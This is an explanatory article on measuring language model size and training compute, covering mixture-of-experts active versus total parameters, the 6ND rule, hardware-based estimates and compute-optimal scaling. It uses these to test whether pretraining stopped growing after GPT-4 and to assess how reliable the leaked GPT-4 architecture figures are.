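# Active parameters, total parameters and training compute: did pretraining stop growing after GPT-4?

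## How is the size of a language model measured?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It calculates these probabilities by multiplying and adding numbers, and the numbers that training can adjust are the model's parameters. "Size" usually means the number of parameters, but people also use it for the amount of arithmetic that went into training. A dense model uses all its parameters on every word, so a bigger one takes more arithmetic to train on the same text. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small part of its parameters on any one word, so its parameter count can grow without a matching increase in arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, was reportedly an MoE model, so whether pretraining has stopped growing since then depends partly on which measure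 of size is used.

### Tokens, pretraining and loss

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would assign higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI make use of what this process produces.

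Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If each word is one token, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is 10 here, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

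The loss means little unless we know the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If another tokenizer splits "chocolate" in two, and the second half is nearly certain given the first (say 0.99), almost the same sum of logarithms is averaged over four tokens, and the loss falls to 1.73 even though the prediction is no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises this problem, along with differences in the test text, and adds that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses whatever later training contributes.

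### One layer of a mixture-of-experts model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, the experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, showed at Google that this could work at scale in language models. A compact example is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe in full. It has 32 layers with eight experts in each. For one token in one layer, the calculation runs like this:

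1. The attention block processes the token, with the same parameters that it uses for every other token. The result is a list of 4,096 numbers, x, which represents the token in its context.
2. The router, a small matrix, multiplies x and yields one score for each of the eight experts.
3. The two experts with the highest scores stay in play. A function known as softmax turns their scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so that scores of 2.0 and 1.0 become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
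4. Both experts process x. The other six do no arithmetic for this token.
5. The layer adds up the two outputs according to their weights. If the router picked experts 3 and 7, the output is 0.73 × E₃(x) + 0.27 × E₇(x).

The next layer has its own router and its own eight experts, so the selection is repeated there. Designs vary, and *RouterInterp* (2026) describes as standard a version that applies softmax to all the experts' scores before dropping the low-scoring experts. This changes the weights given to the chosen experts but not how many run.

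Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialise by subject, as their name suggests, and found that physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in very similar proportions. The patterns they did find had more to do with syntax. For instance, the indentation in computer code kept going to the same experts. An MoE model is therefore a single network, and a user could not get a mathematics model from it by keeping one expert and deleting the rest.

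Shazeer and colleagues observed that, without correction, a router tends to keep selecting the same few experts. Those experts then train faster, so the router selects them even more often. The researchers added a penalty for uneven use during training, and similar penalties remain the usual fix. Uneven use complicates comparisons by parameter count, because an expert that the router almost never selects adds to the total but contributes little to the model.

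Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion its name suggests, because only the feed-forward blocks come in eight copies. From the published dimensions, each expert in each layer has about 176 million parameters, which makes about 45 billion for all the experts, while the attention blocks of all 32 layers have only 1.3 billion. Each token passes through two experts per layer, which together have 11.3 billion parameters. Including attention and the token tables brings this to about 13 billion, which Jiang and colleagues call the active parameter count. Adding experts raises the total but barely changes the active count, which increases when each token passes through more experts.

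DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, takes the design much further. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, counted its parameters layer by layer. A typical layer has 187 million parameters in attention, 1.8 million in the router and 11.3 billion in 257 experts. One expert runs for every token and the router picks eight of the other 256, so each token uses about 396 million expert parameters. The model's first three layers have no experts, and each has a single feed-forward block of that same size. In a layer with experts, attention makes up under 2% of all parameters but about a third of those used for a given token. For the whole model, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, a sparsity ratio (total divided by active) of 18. Meta's 405-billion-parameter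 Llama 3.1 is dense, meaning that every parameter is active, so its ratio is 1.

### Counting the arithmetic of training

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication or addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual shortcut for estimating it, which can be derived in a few lines.

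When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product goes into a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass: one for the parameters themselves, and one for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to continue the chain. So the backward pass costs about 4 FLOP per parameter, and the total is 6. With N parameters and D training tokens,

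training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

In a dense model, N is the parameter count. In an MoE model, N is the number of active parameters, because the experts that the router doesn't select for a token do no arithmetic for it in the forward or backward pass. *Estimation*, the methods page for a database of AI models run by the research group Epoch AI, applies the same rule. Using the total instead is an easy mistake, and for DeepSeek-V3 it would overstate training compute by a factor of 18. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the result.

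*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the approximation with a full operation-by-operation count for six dense models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the approximation. An error of 10% is small compared with the other uncertainties in this subject, but the approximation has omissions that can grow much larger than that.

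The formula 6ND undercounts training compute when contexts are long, because attention compares each token with the tokens before it, and this arithmetic involves no parameters. In the standard dense layout that Kaplan and colleagues use, the omitted arithmetic, as a fraction of what the formula counts, equals the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list x above). For a width of 4,096, that is 2% at a context of 1,024 tokens, 67% at 32,768 and 267% at 131,072. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that small models with large vocabularies also depart from the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 but adds a term for sequence length.

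Some training runs also do some of their arithmetic twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers may discard them and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the compute from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. This extra computation does not train the model any further, and 6ND excludes it.

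Everything after pretraining is potentially the largest omission. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the scores guide changes to the parameters. Generating each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, before any learning, and D excludes these tokens if it counts only the pretraining text. Epoch AI records compute for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) in a separate column, while the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for AI developers include fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data in the total, according to PPC Land's *eu clarifies ai model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A lab's total training compute, by the Commission's definition, could therefore rise while its pretraining compute stayed flat.

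### Counting from the hardware

Outsiders often know neither N nor D. They may still know which chips a developer used and for how long, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out the alternative formula:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%.

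For example, OpenAI said that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or days of work for one Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. At 30% utilisation, the training compute is 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed both the utilisation and the number format. If the true utilisation was 50%, the answer is two-thirds higher. The format can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI reckons that not knowing the format could shift the estimate by a factor of four.

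Because of such gaps, Epoch AI grades its entries by confidence. It is 90% confident that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" entry, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one, and a factor of about 31 of a "speculative" one. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry. These ranges are wide, given that the disputed growth may itself be a factor of ten or less.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. This method assumes that the new model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. The estimates therefore can't be used to test whether capability kept pace with compute, and Epoch AI advises excluding them from any such analysis.

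### Compute-optimal training

Under the 6ND formula, a model with more parameters must be trained on fewer tokens if compute is fixed. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. To find it, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 dense models. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the small models had too little capacity and the large ones had trained on too little text. The lowest point on each curve marked the best model size for that budget.

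As budgets rose, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that a tenfold budget should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, and developers had built very large models on that advice. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute on a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. They also fitted a formula to their results:

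loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 stands for the part of text that no model could predict. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives it, but the ratio is only approximate. The fitted formula itself put the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, not 70 billion, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which better data lowered the best ratio. Developers also deliberately train on more tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. The compute used to train Chinchilla could instead train a model of 35 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens, or 80 per parameter. That model would need half the arithmetic for each answer, so overtraining makes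 sense for a product with many users.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to growth in training compute, even for dense models. If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute brings only a tenfold increase in parameters. If developers overtrain a smaller model, the parameter count can fall while compute rises.

### A toy comparison

Suppose a dense model and an MoE model are each trained on 200 billion tokens. The dense model has 10 billion parameters, with 3 billion in attention and other shared parts and 7 billion in feed-forward blocks. The MoE model has the same 3 billion shared parameters plus 22 experts of 3.5 billion each (summed over all layers), two of which run for each token. It therefore has 3 + 77 = 80 billion total parameters and 3 + 7 = 10 billion active parameters.

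| | Dense model | MoE model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 10 billion | 80 billion |
| Active parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Sparsity ratio | 1 | 8 |
| Training tokens | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Arithmetic to process one token in use | 20 billion FLOP | 20 billion FLOP |
| Memory to hold the parameters, at 2 bytes each | 20 GB | 160 GB |

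The router adds a negligible amount of computation. The MoE model needs more memory than the dense model, however, because any token may need any expert and so all of them must stay loaded, which raises the cost of serving. The gap in gigabytes is larger during training, when gradients and optimiser states must also be stored. In the set-up that Zhang and Su analyse, these bring the total to 14 bytes per parameter, so the dense model needs 140 GB across its chips and the MoE model needs 1,120 GB, before any memory-saving techniques are applied.

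The same number of FLOP can also take different amounts of time on the chips. Routing tokens between experts adds overhead. In experiments by Shazeer and colleagues, the smallest of three MoE models ran at 0.74 trillion operations per second per chip, compared with 1.09 trillion for the best earlier model, but the two larger MoE models ran at 1.22 and 1.56 trillion.

The models also differ in how well they predict. The DeepMind formula comes from dense models and has no term for sparsity. It gives a loss of 2.13 with N at 10 billion and 2.05 with N at 80 billion. The MoE model would probably land somewhere between, and the scaling laws for sparse models address how far below 2.13 it would fall. Shazeer and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training a series of models with roughly the same arithmetic per word and four experts active at a time, varying only the total number of experts.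 The model with four experts, all of them always on, did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. The model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than the one with four, which corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.27. These were tiny networks of a type that predates the transformer, so the size of the gain doesn't carry over to current models. But the gain came from total parameters, and a count of training compute would have shown no difference between the two models.

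Suppose the developer of the dense model replaces it with an MoE model that has 5 billion active and 80 billion total parameters, and trains it on 800 billion tokens. Active parameters halve, total parameters rise eightfold, and training compute doubles.

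## What does the claim that pretraining stopped growing after GPT-4 say?

The developer in that example could truthfully describe the new model as half the size of the old one, twice the size or eight times the size. Arguments about GPT-4's successors have the same problem. People who say that pretraining stopped growing have made, or at least implied, five different claims about frontier models (the most capable of their time) and the runs behind them:

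- Frontier models have fewer total parameters than GPT-4.
- Frontier models have fewer active parameters than GPT-4.
- No training run has used much more compute than GPT-4's.
- No widely deployed model has used much more training compute than GPT-4.
- Base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, have not become better at predicting text.

Forecasters care because earlier progress came with enormous increases in compute. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT, or roughly 10,000 times more for GPT-4 than for GPT-2. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. It probably used less than its immediate predecessor,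 GPT-4.5. Anyone who expects the next jump in ability to arrive on the old schedule therefore has to ask whether compute will keep growing on that schedule too. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord counts stalled pretraining compute among the reasons to expect slower progress.

Some slowdown was likely in any case. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a model 100 times larger every two years would require an unrealistic tenfold increase in computing capacity each year. One every three years would still require a fivefold annual increase.

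### Fewer parameters

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known early statement of the claim at an MIT event in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. He said "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" (Meyer, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, 2023). By "giant", he meant the parameter count. He added that OpenAI would let the count fall, or combine several smaller models, if there were a reason to (BigDATAwire, *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models*, 2023).

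This was a hedged prediction about parameter counts alone. Altman allowed that they could keep growing, according to The Decoder's *Large language models*, and compared the race for parameters to the chip industry's race for clock speed in the 1990s and 2000s. Phone chips are now far more powerful than those old processors, although hardly anyone pays attention to their clock speed. The comparison is compatible with continued growth in training compute, and none of the quoted remarks rule that out. Altman did say that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was describing only OpenAI's plans that month. Even so, BigDATAwire reports that some people took the remark about giant models to mean that GPT-4 might be the last major breakthrough from OpenAI's approach.

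*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024) argues that the trend toward larger models reversed after GPT-4. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, says that parameter counts grew about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4, which he puts at 1.8 trillion. He estimated from prices and serving speeds that the leading models of late 2024 were probably close to an order of magnitude smaller than GPT-4.

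Erdil's claim is about total parameters, not compute. He cites Meta's step from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B as a case in which overtraining raised compute while the model's size stayed the same. He also expected the shrinkage to be temporary, giving an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. He thought that generation would probably come in the first half of 2025.

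It is harder to find anyone who makes the claim about active parameters separately. Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, comes from comparing it with hypothetical scaled-down versions of GPT-4. If those versions keep GPT-4's proportions, their active parameters fall along with the total. His open examples, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, are dense, so their active and total parameter counts are the same.

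But the two claims can conflict for real models. Llama 3.1 is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, less than a quarter of Erdil's total for GPT-4. If GPT-4's sparsity ratio is above 4.4, Llama 3.1 has more active parameters than GPT-4 despite having fewer in total.

### Much more compute

A single much larger run would refute the claim that no run used much more compute than GPT-4's. The usual candidate is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, names GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 as the largest pretraining runs known at the time.

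Tenfold is a large increase by ordinary standards but only half of a GPT generation on a logarithmic scale, so whether it counts as "much more" depends on the comparison. Someone who sets the threshold at a hundredfold can accept the figure for GPT-4.5 and still say that the old pattern broke. Ord writes in his summary only that the scaling-up of pretraining compute "stalled", without specifying a threshold or whether this applies to every run or only to the leading models. Applying it only to the leading models is the more charitable reading, since GPT-4.5 had been out for eight months by then.

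The evidence of a slowdown is much better for leading models. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Both can be true because the models with the most compute were often not the best. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which exceeded that threefold threshold without clearly beating its competitors.

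"The compute of a frontier model in 2025" could mean very different amounts, depending on which models someone includes. In a comment on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about AI compute, estimates that two Chinese open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, each took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5.

The most quoted version of the claim is narrower still. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, OpenAI's leading researchers had completed no successful full-scale pretraining run that the company then "broadly deployed" as a new frontier model. The qualifications matter:

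- The statement covers OpenAI alone. The same passage praises Google for succeeding with Gemini 3.
- It starts from GPT-4o, 14 months after GPT-4, and by Erdil's estimate GPT-4o was already a much smaller model.
- GPT-4.5 came out after GPT-4o, so Patel and colleagues presumably don't regard it as successful, or as broadly deployed.
- "Full-scale" comes without a number, so the statement gives no limit on how much compute OpenAI's later runs used.

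People who repeat the claim tend to drop these conditions. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong forum user gw (2026) links to another SemiAnalysis article and calls it common knowledge that OpenAI "failed to scale up pretraining" for two years before a model code-named Spud, which dates from about March 2026. gw leaves out the condition about deployment but does give the slump an end date.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus shows how a training run can succeed without leading to a product. Anthropic promised the model for late 2024, then removed the promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes two competing explanations. Bloomberg reported that the release had slipped and that recent large runs had disappointed the leading labs. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training the model, that it performed well, and that Anthropic was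 using it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. The article argues that both accounts are probably right, because a dramatically better model would have found buyers even at a high price.

Cost was one reason for Anthropic to prefer the smaller model. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The case shows that a list of released models can leave out a lab's largest run. But none of these reports gives the compute for Claude 3.5 Opus, so we can't conclude that Anthropic trained it with far more compute than GPT-4.

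Epoch AI counts only a model's final training run in its comparisons, and leaves open whether a smaller model's total should also include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

### Better prediction and better products

Few people have clearly argued that base models stopped improving at predicting text. People often said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had hit a wall or reached a plateau, but they usually meant products. One influential report, from The Information, concerned Orion, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5. According to Understanding AI, Orion was better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Redwood Research similarly found that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 did not seem much better, and suggested that the returns to more pretraining compute might have fallen.

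Evidence that larger pretraining runs brought lower returns counts against the claim that pretraining stopped growing, because someone had to carry out those runs for the results to disappoint people. Whether the results were disappointing is also open to dispute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released over eight months. Extrapolating from GPT-4 with ten times the compute, the article finds that GPT-4.5 did about as well as the trend predicts, or better. On that view, GPT-4.5 fell short of people's hopes partly because they expected the gain from a hundredfold increase.

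Until November 2026, outsiders had little data on how well base models predict text. Then Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, find that the loss fell slowly from 2022 through 2025 and much faster afterwards. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a similar curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows the loss of Anthropic's models also falling over time. So both companies' base models became better at predicting the test text, which in OpenAI's case was its own code.

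Raschka thinks OpenAI's record confirms that pretraining never plateaued. That is fair if "plateau" refers to the loss. The record can't show whether the runs became larger, because better data or better training methods can also lower the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

### Which versions can be true together?

Suppose a developer already sells the MoE model from the earlier toy comparison, with 80 billion total parameters, 10 billion active parameters and 200 billion training tokens. Each row below describes a different step the developer could take next. "Yes" means the version of the claim in that column is true afterwards, if ten times the compute counts as "much more".

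| Next step | Fewer total parameters | Fewer active parameters | No run with much more compute | No widely deployed model with much more compute | No better at predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a model with a quarter of the total and active parameters and 40 times the training tokens | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sell a model with four times the total parameters, half the active parameters and twice the tokens | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
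| Sell a dense model with 40 billion parameters and a quarter of the tokens | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use ten times the compute on a large model, keep it in-house to write training text, and sell a model of half the original size with twice the tokens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sell a model with ten times the total and active parameters and the same number of tokens, but much worse text | No | No | No | No | Yes |

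Compute is calculated as 6ND. The model in the top row has a quarter of the active parameters but 40 times the tokens, so it uses ten times the compute despite being smaller in both active and total parameters. In the third row, four times the active parameters and a quarter of the tokens leave compute unchanged. The answers on text prediction follow the direction of the DeepMind formula, except in the bottom row, where the bad text is assumed to outweigh the gain from size.

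For nearly every pair of claims in the table, neither implies the other, because one row has "Yes" for only the first and another has "Yes" for only the second. The exception is the pair about compute. If no training run used much more compute than GPT-4, then no deployed model did either, but the fourth row shows that a run can use much more even when no widely deployed model does. So even a complete survey of popular models can't establish that the largest runs stopped growing. If "much more" means tenfold, GPT-4.5 can refute the claim about runs without refuting the claim about widely deployed models.

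## How large was GPT-4, and how reliable are the figures?

OpenAI has never confirmed the size or design of GPT-4, the baseline for all five claims. The most detailed figures in circulation come from SemiAnalysis. Its article *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) described the model at length for paying subscribers in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release. The details had leaked on Twitter and Pastebin by the next day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

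### The leaked design

*GPT-4’s details are leaked*, a summary of the article that circulated online, describes an MoE model with 120 layers and 16 experts. Each expert has about 111 billion parameters, summed over all layers, and the router sends each token to two of them. Every token also uses about 55 billion shared parameters, which belong to the attention blocks. This gives:

total parameters = 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 1,831 billion

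active parameters = 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion.

The summary rounds these to 1.8 trillion total and 280 billion active parameters. The sparsity ratio is 6.6, compared with 18 for DeepSeek-V3. According to the summary, researchers had reached a lower loss with 64 to 128 experts, but OpenAI chose 16 partly because models with more experts are harder to train.

GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats. It went through ordinary text twice and code four times, so it saw at most 6.5 trillion different tokens. Repeats take as much arithmetic as new text, which makes 13 trillion the right number for calculating training compute.

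According to the summary, OpenAI should have used twice as many tokens for GPT-4's training to be compute-optimal. Whether GPT-4 was trained on too few tokens depends on which parameters we count. It was trained on about 7 tokens per total parameter, well below Chinchilla's 20, but about 47 per active parameter, more than twice Chinchilla's ratio.

Some of the details are consistent with each other. In the standard transformer layout, a feed-forward block has twice as many parameters as an attention block, and 111 billion is almost exactly twice 55 billion. But the summary also says that GPT-4 uses multi-query attention, a memory-saving variant that would roughly halve the attention parameters if the rest of the layout stayed standard, bringing the active count to about 250 billion. The summary also wrongly gives the arithmetic for one token as 560 trillion FLOP, when 2 FLOP for each of 280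 billion parameters is 560 billion. And it includes its writer's own guesses, such as that OpenAI had put together a special collection of college textbooks. The summary may therefore differ in some details from what Patel and Wong wrote.

### Training compute, calculated two ways

At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the leaked figures give:

6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion = 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

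The summary's own figure is 2.15 × 10²⁵. It leaves out later training on images, which reportedly used another 2 trillion tokens. Including that training would add about 15% if all those tokens passed through the same active parameters.

We can also count from the hardware. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% utilisation. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format. Taking the middle of each range:

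25,000 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.34 = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵.

The two results differ by only 1%, but both sets of inputs come from the same source. Dividing 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the peak capacity of 25,000 A100s gives a utilisation of 32.1% for a 100-day run and 35.6% for a 90-day run. Rounded, these figures exactly match the range in the summary, so SemiAnalysis seems to have calculated the utilisation from the parameters and tokens. If so, the hardware calculation is the first calculation in reverse, and their agreement is not additional evidence for the compute estimate.

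The chip count and the duration still limit how large the run can have been. The utilisation they imply is within the usual range of 30–50% for large runs, so the reported model could have been trained on the reported chips. If GPT-4 had three times the reported number of active parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens, the chips would have had to run at about 100% of their peak, which no real training run achieves. The reported cost matches less closely, since at the summary's price of $1 per chip-hour, $63 million pays for 105 days on 25,000 chips, slightly more than the stated 90 to 100.

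### Other evidence about GPT-4's size

Other numbers circulated before July 2023. In March, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) put GPT-4 at 1 trillion parameters. The article draws on eight people for its account of Musk's break with OpenAI, but it gives no source for the parameter count, which it mentions in a single sentence. OpenAI declined to comment.

In June, the programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, replied that he "might have heard the same". The Decoder treats the SemiAnalysis details as confirming most of what Hotz said. The two totals agree to within 4%, but the number of experts differs, and Hotz's version doesn't specify how many parameters are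 active. Ignoring any shared parameters, the active count would be 220 billion with one expert per token and 440 billion with two. Chintala also said that people pass this kind of information around but don't want to say it publicly, so Hotz's and SemiAnalysis's figures could come from the same rumour.

Patel and Wong write that they gathered their information from "many sources", but they don't name any in the free part of the article. In that part, they say only that GPT-4 has more than 1 trillion parameters and is sparse, because a dense model of that size could not have generated text at GPT-4's speed.

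The best support from outside SemiAnalysis came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2024. In the transcript *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he says that OpenAI's state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. He later says that training a GPT model of that size had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 "amp" (presumably Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100). Nvidia made those chips, so Huang may have had direct knowledge of the run. But the leaked figures had been public for eight months, and "apparently" suggests that he was repeating something he had heard. Still, he wasn't simply repeating the leak, because he said the same job would take about 8,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips 90 days, whereas the summary gives 55 days for 8,192 of them.

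Huang also gave a rough figure for training compute. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes him as saying that a chip running at one petaFLOP (a quadrillion operations) per second would need 30 billion seconds, which comes to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the transcript, he gives a range up to 5 × 10²⁵. This is close to the SemiAnalysis figure but can't confirm it, because Huang multiplied the total parameter count by "several trillion" tokens. With the leaked 13 trillion tokens and the usual factor of 6, his method would give 1.4 × 10²⁶.

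Nvidia has since used a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T" to show how fast its newer systems are. The name matches the leaked architecture and total parameter count, but Nvidia doesn't identify the model as GPT-4 and could have based it on public rumours. Neither Huang nor the benchmark's name gives an active parameter count. The total of 1.8 trillion therefore has some support from outside SemiAnalysis, but the active count of 277 billion has almost none.

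Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the figure "low-precision". If its chip count and duration come from SemiAnalysis, the estimate is not independent of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI's database also includes a claim by a competitor, Inflection, that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the previous version, and Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5, the better model, used at least as much. That would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, but Inflection may have relied on the leaked figure for GPT-4.

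A more independent test is to measure how many obscure facts the model can recall. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 usable questions, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model can't deduce such facts, so it has to store them in its parameters. Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. For MoE models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters did.

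GPT-4 scored 68.6%, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, which scored 68.8% and has 671 billion total parameters. Li lists GPT-4 at the rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters rather than estimating its size. But GPT-5.1 scored 68.7%, and Li's formula gives it about 634 billion parameters, with a 90% range of 198 billion to 2.0 trillion. The formula would give GPT-4 a similar range, so 1.8 trillion is possible but close to the upper limit, and Semafor's figure of 1 trillion is further inside the range.

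I would not put much weight on this estimate, because the method can be far off for individual models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but scored like a model with 181 billion when it answered without extended reasoning, while the 284-billion-parameter V4 Flash scored like one with 1.5 trillion. Models also lose points when they decline to answer. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's article *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* still described 1.8 trillion as an industry guess.

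### How much the baseline matters

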